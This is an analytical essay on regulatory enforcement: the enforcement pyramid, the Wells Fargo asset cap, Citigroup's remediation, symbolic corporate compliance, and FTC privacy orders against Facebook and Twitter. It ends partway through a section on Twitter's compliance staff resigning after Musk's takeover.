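*Effectiveness of regulatory interventions on firm behavior* (Huizingh and Mulder, 2015) used random assignment to study Dutch online shops selling clothes and luxury goods. These shops had to display 19 pieces of information, such as delivery costs and the customer's right to cancel. The Dutch Consumer Authority sent 150 of them a letter in an official envelope, explaining the rules and its power to fine shops that broke them. Another 150 shops received nothing.

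After two and a half months, the first group's average compliance score had risen by 2.3 percentage points and the control group's by 0.6, a difference that could be due to chance. About a year and a half after the letter, the authority e-mailed the first group a link to a model website. This time the control group improved slightly more. An industry-wide publicity campaign had no detectable effect either.

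The shops could have complied by adding a few lines to their websites, so cost was probably not the obstacle. Most were tiny businesses, and some may not have read the letter. Huizingh and Mulder also suggest that shops that ignored the letter and suffered no consequences may have learned that they could safely ignore the e-mail. Because the authority never escalated, the experiment does not test escalation, only what the base of the pyramid can achieve when firms see no sign of the upper levels. Huizingh and Mulder cite an earlier tax study by Iyer and colleagues, which found that letters raised compliance when they told businesses that detection had become more likely.

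*Responsive regulation (4)*, on the regulation blog Regulatory Frontlines, reports a systematic review that found 30 articles directly assessing the approach, covering 24 separate cases. Responsive regulation did better than the alternatives in eight cases and worse in six. In the other ten, the outcome depended on how officials applied it, or there was no clear difference. Half of the positive results included no numbers. This is weak support for the pyramid as a general approach, though the cases vary so much that an average would be a poor guide for any particular regulator.

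### Objections and replies

Some critics argue that the pyramid is unfair. Baldwin and Black describe the legal scholar Karen Yeung's objection that the regulator's response should depend on the seriousness of the breach, not on whether the firm cooperates. A cooperative company that has harmed millions of people could escape with advice, while a stubborn company could face severe penalties for a minor breach. Guidelines can limit such inconsistencies, but detailed ones make the system slower and less responsive. The regulator can avoid part of the problem by basing the fine on the harm already done and using the firm's later behaviour to decide how far to escalate the corrective order.

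Regular friendly contact can also lead a regulator to adopt the industry's point of view. To prevent this, Ayres and Braithwaite proposed giving public interest groups a formal role in enforcement, with access to information and legal powers of their own. EPIC's successful comments on the Illuminate order were a mild version of this. Critics reply that such groups could become unaccountable "shadow regulators", that people will dispute whom they represent, and that adding another party could cause gridlock.

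Starting with persuasion is a bad idea if the first mistake could be a catastrophe, or if the firm will never be persuaded. Baldwin and Black point out that competition or industry culture may influence a company much more than its regulator does. Braithwaite later accepted part of this criticism. He still recommended starting with negotiation, but the next step would depend on the type of firm. Willing firms would get more dialogue, calculating firms would face deterrence, and regulators would stop incompetent or irrational firms from operating, for example by revoking their licences. Regulators would have to tell these types apart, and research on nursing homes casts doubt on how distinct they are.

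Escalation can also do harm. Gezelius argues that tit for tat is most likely to work where the law matches people's own sense of right and wrong, meaning that they support what it requires, accept the authority of those who made it, and agree about who deserves blame. Otherwise, a regulator that escalates will be punishing people who think they have done nothing wrong. Gezelius bases this hypothesis on earlier research on why people comply and does not test it with new measurements. Regulatory Frontlines cites a Dutch study of food and product safety, which found that firms tended to see inspectors as harsher than the inspectors intended, and that tough treatment of already sceptical firms risked a "vicious circle of antagonism".

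Politicians may also turn against a regulator that escalates. In 2002 and 2003, chief executives of several large Australian companies publicly attacked Allan Fels, chairman of the competition regulator, partly over his use of publicity. According to *What Do Australian Businesses Really Think of the ACCC* (Parker and Nielsen, 2007), the complaints led the government to commission an independent review of the competition law and how the regulator had applied it. The complaints may also be why the government offered Fels a shorter second term.

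Perhaps for such reasons, regulators often do not escalate step by step. Mascini (2013), in *Why was the enforcement pyramid so influential?*, notes that gradual escalation has proved hard to carry out. He suggests that the enforcement pyramid appeals to officials partly because it justifies the professional freedom they already want. In his view, its popularity has also led scholars to neglect the larger questions about regulating capitalist economies that mattered to Ayres and Braithwaite.

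### The cap on Wells Fargo's growth

Wells Fargo, one of the largest American banks, was already under consent orders from 2016 when the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, imposed a much harsher restriction in February 2018. Employees had opened millions of accounts and credit cards without customers' knowledge, and the bank had also committed abuses in its car loan and mortgage businesses. The Federal Reserve barred Wells Fargo from growing beyond its size at the end of 2017, about $1.95 trillion in assets, until the bank improved its governance and risk management. The bank could still take deposits and make loans, according to the Federal Reserve's *Responding to widespread consumer abuses and compliance breakdowns by Wells Fargo* (2018). Each director had to sign the order, and the bank was to replace four of them within the year.

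The cap cost the bank more the longer it lasted. InvestmentNews' *Wells Fargo asset cap has hit bank hard* (2020) reports a Bloomberg estimate that the bank had lost about $4 billion in profits by August 2020, roughly what it paid in the same period to settle with the Justice Department and three other regulators. The estimate assumes that the bank would otherwise have grown as fast and as profitably as its competitors, which is uncertain. The cap remained in force for almost five more years. *Wells Fargo's seven-year freeze sees rivals surge ahead* reports that other large US banks increased their assets by 18.5% to 141.8% from the end of 2017 to early 2025.

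In the deterrence model, the cap removed most of the uncertainty that weakens a fine. The Federal Reserve did not have to detect a new violation or win a new case to maintain the pressure. The cap cost the bank money every quarter, and only the Federal Reserve could lift it.

Even so, the bank was slow to respond. On the day of the announcement, its chief executive, Tim Sloan, told analysts that the bank might satisfy the Federal Reserve by the end of September 2018. American Banker's *Wells Fargo's asset cap is turning 5. How will it end?* reports that he moved the date to 2019, and then later again, before the bank stopped making predictions. The Federal Reserve had meanwhile rejected the bank's first plan.

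Congressional staff from both parties blamed the bank's management. The Democratic majority staff of the House Financial Services Committee (2020) found that key leaders had concentrated on getting the cap lifted instead of fixing the bank's risk management. The committee's Republican staff concluded that the bank was no closer to complying when Sloan resigned in March 2019 than when he took over in 2016. It had routinely submitted incomplete plans and missed deadlines. Yet in the month he resigned, Sloan told the committee that the bank was "in compliance" with its orders, according to The Hill's *House report says Wells Fargo misled lawmakers about regulatory failures*.

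The cap therefore gave the bank's leaders a strong reason to want it lifted, but at first they seem to have pursued that goal without making the necessary changes. If the Federal Reserve had accepted the first plan, the cap could have ended after producing little more than documents.

Charlie Scharf, who became Wells Fargo's chief executive in October 2019, said he spent more than half his time on the controls that regulators wanted, but problems continued. Regulators fined the bank $250 million in 2021 over its mortgage business, and in 2022 it agreed to a $3.7 billion settlement with the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. The bureau's director, Rohit Chopra, said he was concerned that the bank's new products and growth plans had delayed reform.

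In June 2025 the Federal Reserve (2025) lifted the cap, more than seven years after imposing it. It did so after reviewing the bank's work and the outside assessments and carrying out its own assessment. It kept the rest of the order until the bank had shown that its improvements were effective and had completed a second outside review. The order ended in March 2026, and the Federal Reserve (2026) described the remediation work as having "spanned nearly a decade".

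It is hard to know how much of the change the cap caused. The bank also had new leaders and other orders to satisfy, and no similar bank went through the same scandals without a cap. Outsiders cannot easily judge the quality of the fix either, because the Federal Reserve kept its detailed criteria confidential. Representative Maxine Waters and Senator Elizabeth Warren argued in a June 2025 letter, published by the House Financial Services Committee Democrats, that the Federal Reserve had lifted the cap too early and without publishing the evidence. They also listed penalties the bank had received while under the cap.

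### What escalation needs

Escalation depends on repeated contact, because a firm has to expect the regulator to return. Bank supervisors deal with large banks continually, but the Dutch web shops heard from their regulator twice in a year and a half. Baldwin and Black note that in some industries regulators and firms meet too rarely for a pyramid to work. The time between contacts also matters in Harrington's model, where an ordinary firm with a 10% chance of inspection each period waits ten periods on average. If a period is a month, the wait is less than a year, but if a period is a year, the firm may have replaced the product before anyone inspects it.

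The regulator also needs good information about whether the firm has reformed. Baldwin and Black studied enforcement by Britain's environment and agriculture department. They found that fisheries inspectors could rarely get this information because boats move around, landing sites are scattered along the coast, and crews report their own catches. In some cases, inspectors sent written warnings only if the evidence would have stood up in court, so even a mild step required nearly as much proof as a harsh one. Where several agencies share responsibility, as with illegal waste dumping, firms may also be unsure whose demands to take seriously.

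Mistakes do more harm as sanctions become harder to reverse. Cason and Gangadharan contrast Harrington's two-group model with an earlier one by Greenberg (1984), which has a third group for habitual offenders that no firm can ever leave. In theory, this greatly reduces violations. But if inspectors sometimes fail a firm that has complied, every firm eventually ends up in the third group, and the regulator has to inspect all of them in every period.

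Finally, the regulator needs a severe sanction that it can realistically use. Baldwin and Black cite the Macrory review, a 2006 British review of penalties, which found that many regulators had no such credible threat. Court fines were often too low to deter calculating offenders. A sanction can also be too severe to be credible. If the only strong sanction is to close down a major utility, everyone knows that the regulator will not use it.

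A regulator that can only ban a widely used product faces a similar difficulty. Some critics wanted the authorities to break up Wells Fargo, which would have disrupted millions of customers. The asset cap held back the bank's profits but still let customers use their accounts and take out loans, so the Federal Reserve was able to keep the cap in place for seven years.

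## Why do firms answer orders with paperwork?

The Federal Reserve's cap on Wells Fargo's growth gave the bank a strong financial reason to satisfy the regulator, yet the bank's first response was a plan that the Fed rejected. Research on companies suggests six causes of this kind of response, and several can apply to the same firm. Some make paper compliance attractive, while others make a real fix difficult even for managers who want one.

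### Vague duties let firms define compliance

The sociologist Lauren Edelman developed the best-known theory of symbolic compliance by studying Title VII, the American law against discrimination at work. She called the process legal endogeneity, because the organisations a law regulates end up supplying its meaning. As Waldman (2020) describes it in *Privacy Law's False Promise*, the process begins when a law uses broad terms and a firm's lawyers and compliance staff have to decide what they mean in practice. They tend to present the law to managers as a risk of being sued. The firm then sets up structures that look lawful, such as a nondiscrimination policy, training and a diversity office. As these become common, judges start to treat them as evidence that a firm is obeying the law.

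Edelman and colleagues tested the last step in *When Organizations Rule*, using a random sample of 1,024 federal court opinions on employment discrimination from 1965 to 1999. Over time, judges became more likely to infer from the mere presence of such structures that an employer had not discriminated. They did so most often when the plaintiffs had little clout, and when the case depended on features of the organisation that a court could not observe. Much of what happens to personal data inside a technology company is equally hard for outsiders to observe.

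Waldman, a law professor, argues that privacy law is going the same way. The GDPR requires privacy "by design and by default" but does not specify what engineers must build. It requires "unambiguous" consent for ordinary data and "explicit" consent for sensitive data, and Waldman found no official document explaining what more a firm must do to make unambiguous consent explicit. The FTC has faulted several companies for failing to inform customers "adequately" but has never defined the word. It brings only about ten privacy cases a year, so a company may use its own interpretation for years before any regulator or court considers it.

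Some scholars think the law is clearer than this. Margot Kaminski argues that guidance from the European Data Protection Board explains what the GDPR's broad terms mean, as lawmakers intended. Solove and Hartzog believe that lawyers can work out what the FTC expects by reading its orders together. Waldman replies that the people who do this reading are under pressure from their employers.

Specific wording can make it harder for a firm to answer an order with paperwork. If an order required "appropriate safeguards for children", the hypothetical chatbot company could decide what was appropriate. It would have much less room to do that if the order listed what children must not receive.

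### Compliance programmes can reduce the penalty

Courts and regulators often treat a firm more leniently if it has a compliance programme. Australia's competition regulator, for example, persuaded courts to consider these programmes when they set penalties. A lawyer interviewed by Parker and Nielsen said companies revamped their programmes after getting into trouble with the regulator as "a strategy in minimising the penalty".

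The law professor Kimberly Krawiec warned in 2003 that the outward signs of an effective compliance programme "are easily mimicked", while courts and regulators struggle to judge whether the programme works. Jennings (2021) quotes her in *Follow-up Enforcement*, an article on what happens after firms settle. A company with a serious programme and one with a copied programme can hand over much the same manual. If both get the same reduction in penalties, companies can save money by copying.

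Parker and Nielsen describe a price-fixing case in which training programmes existed on paper. Companies that installed fire protection systems in Queensland had formed a cartel. In late 1993, the parent company of one of them began introducing training for its subsidiaries, with manuals, seminars and a computer module. None of the three managers implicated attended any training while the cartel was running, and the company had no system to make sure they did. At another firm, a manager missed a training session in late 1995 and kept going to cartel meetings until May 1997.

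In that case the regulator uncovered the weaknesses. In another, over a television advertisement by a company called Wizard, the judge at first thought the company had a full-time compliance officer and a formal programme. Cross-examination of two executives showed that compliance was only part of one manager's job, and the company never produced the document that supposedly contained the programme. Parker and Nielsen conclude that courts can tell symbolic programmes from real ones. But the judge in the Wizard case had heard witnesses questioned under oath, which rarely happens in FTC privacy cases because nearly all of them settle.

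### Privacy staff often lack power over products

A programme can also fail because the people who run it cannot change the product. Waldman's *Industry Unbound* reports on nearly four years of fieldwork inside the technology industry, during which he interviewed engineers, lawyers and privacy staff, observed design processes and reviewed internal procedures. Paul Ohm, in a Jotwell review, puts the number of interviews at 125.

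Waldman found that managers moved money away from privacy work, cut privacy departments off from the rest of the company, and placed privacy advocates in reporting lines that stifled them. Engineers worked on narrow technical problems and came to see privacy as someone else's responsibility. In the earlier article, Waldman quotes a former Google employee whose manager had said that "privacy checked the boxes, so we can go ahead". Three interviewees sensed that the privacy team, whose job included auditing new designs, didn't really want to get in the way.

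According to Waldman, most of these employees cared about privacy. Ohm describes one of the pressures on them as an "access trap", in which staff limit their objections because they believe managers will otherwise exclude them from decisions. Hiring privacy officers who care more would therefore achieve little unless they also had more authority.

How staff present the law to executives also matters. A deputy general counsel told Waldman that many privacy risk programmes he had seen dealt mainly with risks to the company, such as fines, lawsuits and bad publicity. The GDPR is concerned with risks to the people whose data a company holds. Waldman accepts that the prospect of a fine of 4% of turnover gets executives' attention and gives privacy staff a say in decisions. But it also encourages executives to do only enough to keep the company out of trouble.

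Interviews cannot establish how common these problems are, and people frustrated with their employers may be more eager to talk. *Privacy Law in Practice*, a smaller study by Gulati-Gilbert and Weitzner based on ten interviews with privacy experts, also highlights organisational obstacles.

### The order may threaten the firm's income

Executives told Waldman openly that privacy would hurt their business. One start-up executive said that data meant better targeting, which meant more money and more investment. Another admitted that restrictive privacy law was bad for the company.

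Suppose a company earns €100 million a year from an unlawful use of data. It can stop and lose the whole €100 million, or it can continue and set up a privacy programme for €5 million a year. The programme would leave it with €95 million a year, less any further fines, and might persuade the regulator that the problem was under control. In the deterrence model, paperwork can be a cheap way to reduce the chance of the next fine.

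If this explanation is right, firms should most readily carry out the duties that cost them little or help their business. Parker and Nielsen's survey of large Australian companies fits this. About 91% had a system for handling customers' complaints, which also helps them keep customers. Measures that could expose price-fixing were much rarer, and Parker and Nielsen point out that a company may gain nothing immediate from avoiding price-fixing.

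Still, firms sometimes make large changes they would not have chosen. *Building Better Compliance*, an essay in the *Texas Law Review*'s online edition, cites research on industrial pollution by Gunningham, Kagan and Thornton. The biggest improvements they recorded, cuts of 80% to 90% in some contaminated discharges, came in response to regulation rather than to pressure from communities and activists.

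### The firm may be unable to comply

A company can write a data policy in a week, but rebuilding the systems that hold the data may take years. Citigroup, one of the largest American banks, has been trying to satisfy its regulators since 2020. That year the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, found that Citigroup's risk management, internal controls and data governance were inadequate for its size and complexity. Butcher reports in *This could be good news for Citi people* that the bank hired thousands of people to work on the problems.

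The OCC fined Citigroup $400 million, and the Federal Reserve also ordered the bank to make changes. In 2024 regulators added about $136 million in penalties because the bank had been too slow to improve its data quality, and the OCC amended its order. The OCC lifted the amendment in December 2025, but the original order remains in force, according to Almazora (2026), in *Citi sees Q3 profit jump as wealth unit books record $38B*.

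One of the remaining difficulties is data tracing, the ability to follow a total in the bank's accounts back to the records it came from. Writing a policy does not achieve this. Somebody has to map how figures move between systems, which is harder where the systems are old or poorly connected. This year the bank's internal auditors rejected some of the tracing work, which briefly slowed progress. The chief executive, Jane Fraser, has said the required work is about 90% complete.

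Citigroup spent $3.3 billion on its transformation programme last year, about six times the two sets of penalties combined. A bank that hoped to satisfy regulators with documents alone would have had little reason to spend so much, though some of the money probably paid for improvements it wanted anyway. The auditors' refusal is also a good sign. Wells Fargo, by contrast, routinely sent its regulators incomplete plans.

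It is unclear whether the 2024 penalties helped. Citigroup may have sped up in response to them, since the OCC withdrew its amendment the following year. But the work was already under way, and a fine doesn't make disorganized records easier to fix. Citigroup hopes to give regulators an internal audit by the first quarter of 2027, according to PYMNTS's *Citi Readies Audit to Seek End of Federal Oversight and Speed Growth* (2026). The Federal Reserve and the OCC would then decide whether to end the orders.

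In November 2026 news emerged of another error at Citigroup. Its British securities unit had understated its risk-weighted assets, which determine how much capital a bank must hold, by about $35 billion. The unit had used an internal model that regulators had not approved for those trades. *350亿美元风险被漏算，华尔街巨头再翻车* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that the bank found the error in the summer and put more capital into the unit, which it says always met the regulatory minimum. The amount was about 2.7% of the group's risk-weighted assets, and analysts led by Mike Mayo at Wells Fargo judged the mistake minor in regulatory terms. Still, it came to light after Citigroup had spent six years improving its data and risk controls.

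Privacy orders can run into the same difficulty. The GDPR lets people ask a company to erase their data, so the company needs systems that can find it. Gulati-Gilbert and Weitzner describe the data management that modern privacy laws require as technically challenging. A company that cannot locate every copy of a record can adopt a deletion policy immediately but still be unable to follow it.

Missed deadlines alone don't show whether a firm is unable or unwilling to comply. To tell which, a regulator can look at what the firm has spent on the repairs, whether its own auditors are free to reject the work, and whether it keeps launching products that depend on the unrepaired system.

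### Enforcers may not come back to check

American enforcers often reduce a firm's penalty at settlement in return for promises to reform. Jennings objects that the firm gets its reward before anyone knows whether the reforms will work. In 2013, for example, the fashion company Ralph Lauren reached a non-prosecution agreement in a foreign bribery case with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American financial markets regulator. The agreement listed the company's remedial steps, including an amended anti-corruption policy, translated into eight languages, and in-person training for certain employees. Such steps might well reduce bribery, but the list doesn't show whether they did.

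Suppose an enforcer cuts a €200 million penalty by €50 million because a firm promises training that will cost €5 million. The firm gains €45 million by signing, and it keeps that gain even if the training achieves nothing, unless the enforcer finds a new violation and acts on it.

Jennings argues that enforcers often don't punish firms that break settlements. Monitoring misses many violations, and enforcers generally prefer bringing new cases to policing old ones. To take back the benefits of a settlement, officials usually need internal approval and must respect the firm's contractual and due process rights. Their main sanction may be to revive the prosecution, which could hurt innocent employees and shareholders, so they reserve it for the worst cases.

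Jennings cites the campaign group Public Citizen, which counted agreements in which the US Justice Department had postponed or dropped charges in return for reform. Thirty-eight of the companies later faced another criminal enforcement action, and only seven of these suffered consequences for breaching their agreement. Repeat offenders accounted for 15% of the 535 agreements since 1992. These figures include only the companies that enforcers caught again.

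*Building Better Compliance* criticises regulators for counting rules, audits and penalties, which are easy to count, instead of finding out whether firms' behaviour changed. Campbell (2026), in *Study shows decade-long decline in federal enforcement activity*, reports that public citations by American bank regulators have fallen steadily for ten years under both parties, which could mean that banks are behaving better or that regulators are checking less.

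Jennings would give firms credit only for results they can demonstrate. The enforcer and the firm would first agree on an objective. The firm would then look for the root causes of the violation, carry out a plan, develop ways to assess it, and adjust it as necessary. A final assessment would determine the credit. In the example, the firm would have to show less bribery before it received the €50 million. But somebody has to make that assessment, and enforcers who lack the time to check old settlements may lack the time for this too. Jennings adds that the problems are probably worst among generalist agencies, such as criminal prosecutors, and less severe among specialist regulators.

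### How much Australian firms put into practice

Parker and Nielsen surveyed companies using yes-or-no questions about 21 elements of a good system for complying with competition and consumer law. About three-quarters of the companies had half of the elements or fewer, and only 6% had more than three-quarters of them.

| What the company reported | Share answering yes |
|---|---|
| A clearly defined system for customers' complaints | 91% |
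| A written policy on complying with the law | 45% |
| Regular compliance reports from managers | 26% |
| At least half of employees attended a seminar on the law in the past five years | 21% |
| Systematic outside audits for breaches | 17% |
| An employee disciplined for breaching the policy in the past five years | 12% |

Parker and Nielsen describe the overall picture as "partial, symbolic and half-hearted". Companies were most likely to have the elements that were easy to adopt and least likely to have those that would show whether the policy worked. The discipline figure is ambiguous, because a company whose employees never broke the policy would also have answered no. They cite a British survey from 2000 that found a similar gap. Of 141 companies, 77% claimed to have a competition compliance programme, but only 41% evaluated it in any way.

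Companies that the regulator had investigated in the previous six years had gone further with training, management reporting, and performance measurement and discipline, after allowing for size and industry. An explicit requirement to set up or improve a programme had an additional effect only on performance measurement and discipline, which are the hardest elements to introduce and probably the most expensive. An order may therefore be most useful when it requires the things a firm would otherwise leave out.

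### When formal programmes become real practice

The legal scholars Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan were more hopeful about privacy staff. They interviewed leading corporate privacy officers and argued that these officers, along with the FTC, privacy advocates and the press, had shifted companies' attention from procedures such as consent notices to what consumers expect. In their view, vague law can be useful because it gives capable people inside a company room to go beyond a checklist. A privacy lawyer quoted in Axios' *The privacy smokescreen* (2019) also called it a mistake to conclude that privacy assessments don't work.

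Bamberger and Mulligan interviewed leading privacy officers, who are likely to work at companies that take privacy seriously, while Waldman also asked engineers what happened to the officers' advice. Both accounts may be accurate for the people interviewed. Even scholars who study symbolic compliance accept that compliance structures can have real effects. *Political Economy and Working Law* (2019), a review of Edelman's book on the theory, notes that the corporate approach to compliance is not always harmful. Waldman agrees that an equal opportunity policy can help when a company takes it seriously.

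Parker and Nielsen found some support for this. Companies with more formal elements also reported better everyday management of compliance, such as passing problems quickly to people who could fix them. But the companies described themselves at a single point in time, so well-run companies may simply have been more likely to adopt formal systems.

Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied when firms follow through on promises to police themselves. They used data from 1993 to 2003 on American industrial plants covered by the Clean Air Act, some of which had made such promises. Plants were more likely to follow through when regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and when they had promised without an explicit threat of sanctions. Plants with a history of poor compliance were significantly less likely to follow through.

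This is discouraging for orders that rely on compliance programmes, because a firm under an order has usually broken the law and made its promises under threat. The regulator cannot change either fact, but it can watch the firm closely afterwards.

The table below lists, for each cause, a sign that regulators can look for and the kind of order most likely to help. The suggested orders are based on how each cause works, but researchers have not compared them in a controlled test.

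| Cause | Visible sign | Order that addresses it |
|---|---|---|
| Vague duties | The firm's report describes procedures and gives no results | States the result the firm must achieve and how the regulator will test it |
| A programme reduces the penalty | The firm improves its programme when an investigation starts, and the managers involved skip the training | Gives credit for demonstrated results and requires records of attendance and discipline |
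| Privacy staff lack power | Staff review products late and never stop a launch | Gives a named senior person the power to block a release, and requires written reasons from anyone who overrules them |
| The order threatens income | The firm changes everything except the profitable practice | Bans or limits the practice itself, with a periodic penalty larger than the gain |
| The firm cannot comply | The firm spends heavily but misses deadlines, or its own auditors reject the work | Sets deadlines in stages, tests each stage and restricts new products that depend on the faulty system |
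| Nobody checks | The case closes on the firm's own account | Fixes a date for the regulator's retest and holds back part of the settlement's benefits until the firm passes |

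## What happened at Facebook and Twitter under 20-year US privacy orders?

The FTC put Twitter under a 20-year consent order in 2011 and Facebook under one in 2012. Both orders required outside professionals to report on the company every two years, which should make it harder for a firm to comply only on paper. The FTC later accused both companies of violating their orders for years while those checks were in place.

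### Facebook's 2012 order

The FTC's original complaint against Facebook had eight counts. It alleged that the company had:

1. let apps read information that users had restricted to their friends, if one of those friends used the app;
2. redesigned its privacy settings in December 2009 without telling users that this overrode some of their earlier choices;
3. applied the redesign to information it already held, without users' consent;
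4. told users that apps could see only the information they needed, when they could see almost all of it;
5. promised not to share personal information with advertisers, and then shared it;
6. given some apps a "verified" badge without checking them more closely than others;
7. kept photos and videos accessible after users had deleted their accounts;
8. falsely claimed to follow an agreement on transferring data from Europe to the United States.

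Facebook settled without admitting the allegations. The order barred it from misleading users about privacy and required it to get their express consent before sharing information more widely than their settings allowed. The company also had to run a comprehensive privacy programme, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion*.

Three of the eight counts concerned apps, so both sides knew in 2012 that apps were a weak point. But Facebook kept letting apps collect data about their users' friends. In 2014 a researcher, Aleksandr Kogan, collected such data through a personality quiz. About 270,000 people installed it, and it gathered data on as many as 87 million, more than 300 for each person who had agreed to take part. Kogan passed data to Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy.

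Facebook announced in April 2014 that it would end apps' access to data about users' friends, but gave existing apps another year. In 2019 the FTC alleged that the company then made private exceptions for dozens of developers, some lasting until 2018. It also alleged that, four months after the 2012 order became final, Facebook removed a notice warning users about their friends' apps from its privacy settings page.

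### Why the assessments missed it

The accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC) wrote three favourable reports on Facebook's privacy programme, covering August 2012 to February 2017. The period covered by the last one includes December 2015, when Facebook learned from a newspaper that Kogan had passed on the data. The public heard little about it until a whistleblower came forward in 2018.

Under the 2012 order, Facebook described its own privacy controls for each assessment. The assessor then explained why they suited a company of Facebook's size and business, tested whether they were operating, and certified that they gave "reasonable assurance" of protecting users' information.

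In a 2016 article, the law professor Chris Hoofnagle objected to the common practice of calling the FTC's privacy assessments audits. In accounting, he explained, the client defines the standard for an assessment and the accountant certifies that the client meets it. The lawyer Megan Gray developed the criticism in a 2018 white paper, *Understanding and Improving Privacy "Audits" under FTC Orders*, which found that the reports relied heavily on company management's own statements and gave readers little idea of what the assessor had tested.

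Suppose a company has a control requiring every app developer to accept its data policy. The assessor picks 50 developers, finds that all 50 clicked "accept", and passes the control. The assessor has done the job correctly, but nobody has checked what the developers did with the data. The FTC's 2019 complaint described something similar at Facebook, which relied on developers accepting its terms, did not screen them before giving them access, and punished violations unevenly, partly according to how much money a developer brought in.

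The New York Times reported in November 2018 that PwC's first assessment, in 2013, had found little evidence that Facebook checked whether phone makers with access to user data followed its policies. PwC still passed the programme, and the finding was redacted from the public version, so outsiders could not see it. The FTC should have had the full report, because the order required Facebook to submit the first assessment, but the FTC had to ask for later ones.

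Facebook also chose PwC, subject to the FTC's approval, and paid it. An assessor that gives a client a failing report may lose that client. There is no proof that payment affected PwC's conclusions. A completely independent assessor might well have reached the same ones, since it would have tested the same controls Facebook had written.

### The $5 billion settlement

In July 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion, about 9% of its 2018 revenue. The FTC could seek a penalty this time because Facebook was already under an order. Facebook had warned investors in April to expect a penalty of up to $5 billion, and its shares rose when news of the deal leaked in July.

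The settlement also required Facebook's board to set up a privacy committee of independent directors, whom the chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, could not remove on his own. Compliance officers would run the privacy programme, and only the committee could dismiss them. Zuckerberg and these officers each had to certify every quarter that the programme complied, and faced personal civil and criminal liability for a false statement. Facebook had to review the privacy risks of each new product before launching it. It could no longer target advertising using phone numbers that people had given for account security.

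The FTC approved the deal by three votes to two. The majority argued that a court was unlikely to order as much if the agency sued. Commissioner Rohit Chopra objected in his dissent that the settlement did not change the business model that had caused the violations, and let senior executives off without proper investigation. A federal judge approved the settlement in April 2020.

Three years later, on May 3, 2023, the FTC said that the new programme had serious gaps. Its evidence included the new outside assessor's first report, which had found several weaknesses. The FTC also alleged that Facebook, by then renamed Meta, had let app developers keep access to data after promising to cut it off, and had misled parents about whom their children could talk to in its Messenger Kids app. It proposed changing the order again. According to Bloomberg Law's *Court Revives Facebook Challenge to FTC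 Settlement Revision* (2025), the changes included a ban on selling information about minors for targeted advertising. The FTC also proposed barring Meta from launching new products until the assessor confirmed that its programme fully complied.

The case has since been about who may change the order. Notice & Comment's *D.C. Circuit Review*, a law blog post, explains that Facebook had agreed that the FTC would reopen its old case and put the new duties in an administrative order, not in the court's own order. The FTC argues that it can therefore modify the order itself, and Meta argues that only the court can. At a November 2024 hearing, Meta's lawyer also said that the company "vigorously" disputed the facts (transcript, FTC, 2024).

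In March 2024 the D.C. Circuit (2024), the federal appeals court in Washington, denied Meta an injunction. It was not persuaded by Meta's claim that enforcing an order the company had agreed to was unfair. But in May 2025 the same court ruled that the judge who approved the settlement could hear Meta's challenge. Law360's *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement* reports that on November 12, 2026, Meta's lawyer was still arguing to that judge that he alone had jurisdiction. By then, three and a half years after the FTC made its allegations, nobody had ruled on whether they were true.

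New Mexico has meanwhile moved faster on the older Cambridge Analytica scandal. In September 2026 a jury there found that Facebook had broken the state's consumer protection law 43 million times, and in October the judge set the penalty at $25 billion. Smalley (2026), in *Meta on the spot for $25 billion under New Mexico privacy ruling*, reports that the judge had reduced it from an initial $220 billion. The final penalty is five times the FTC's settlement, but it does not enforce the FTC's order.

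### How Twitter used security data for advertising

Twitter's first order followed two break-ins in 2009, when intruders got control of its internal tools and sent fake messages from accounts including Barack Obama's. The 2011 order required Twitter to run an information security programme, get outside assessments every two years, and be honest about how it protected users' private information.

From about May 2013 to September 2019, Twitter asked users for phone numbers and email addresses to secure their accounts, for instance by sending login codes. Its advertising systems then matched these against customer lists that advertisers had uploaded, so a shop could reach its customers on Twitter through numbers they had given only for security. Twitter did not give the numbers to advertisers. The practice affected more than 140 million users, according to a comment by 15 advocacy groups that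 the advertising watchdog Check My Ads (2026) published.

The assessments probably missed this because they covered security, meaning whether outsiders could break in. An assessor could find the numbers well protected while Twitter misused them in its own advertising system.

Twitter itself disclosed the practice in October 2019. In May 2022 it paid the US Treasury $150 million, roughly $1 for each affected user, and accepted a new 20-year order. Users got a notice near the top of their timeline, which the company could remove once they had scrolled past it. The *Stipulated Order for Civil Penalty, Monetary Judgment, and Injunctive Relief* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2022) sets out the terms.

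### How the FTC rewrote its orders

Twitter's second order is much more detailed than its first, partly because of a case the FTC lost. In 2018 a federal appeals court refused to enforce the FTC's order against LabMD, a medical testing company, because it told LabMD to make its data security reasonable without saying what the company had to do or stop doing. In January 2020 the FTC announced that its new data security orders would be more specific, hold assessors to a higher standard and involve senior executives and boards.

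The table compares the weaknesses of the older orders with Twitter's 2022 terms.

| Weakness of older orders | What Twitter's 2022 order requires | What the firm still controls |
|---|---|---|
| Assessors relied on management's word | No finding may rest mainly on it, and the assessor must list the evidence and explain why it is sufficient | The firm identifies the risks its safeguards must address |
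| Assessments covered security only | They also cover privacy, including how the firm uses data | The firm decides which new products pose a material risk and so need a full review |
| Nobody senior was answerable | A senior manager certifies compliance each year, and the board receives the written programme every quarter | The manager may rely on what experts in the company report |
| The FTC saw few reports | The first assessment goes to the FTC automatically | The firm keeps later ones unless the FTC asks for them |
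| The firm paid the assessor | No change, though the FTC must approve the choice | The firm proposes the assessor and pays the bill |

Twitter must write a privacy review for each product that poses a material risk. Among other things, the review has to explain why the company thinks its notice to users is good enough, which safeguards it rejected, and why. This gives an assessor or an FTC lawyer a record to check. But the review still relies on the company to judge its own products honestly, and a badly motivated reviewer could fill in every section without doing so.

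Some evidence suggests that the changes helped. PwC passed Facebook three times under the old terms, while the first report under the stricter 2019 terms found weaknesses that the FTC could act on. But this evidence comes from only one company, and different assessors wrote the reports.

### The instruction Twitter's staff did not carry out

Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022 and later renamed it X. The chief information security officer and the chief compliance officer resigned on November 9, and the chief privacy officer resigned the next day. The company had until November 22 to set up its new privacy and security programme. In December it told the FTC that Musk was its only director, so reports to the board then went only to him.

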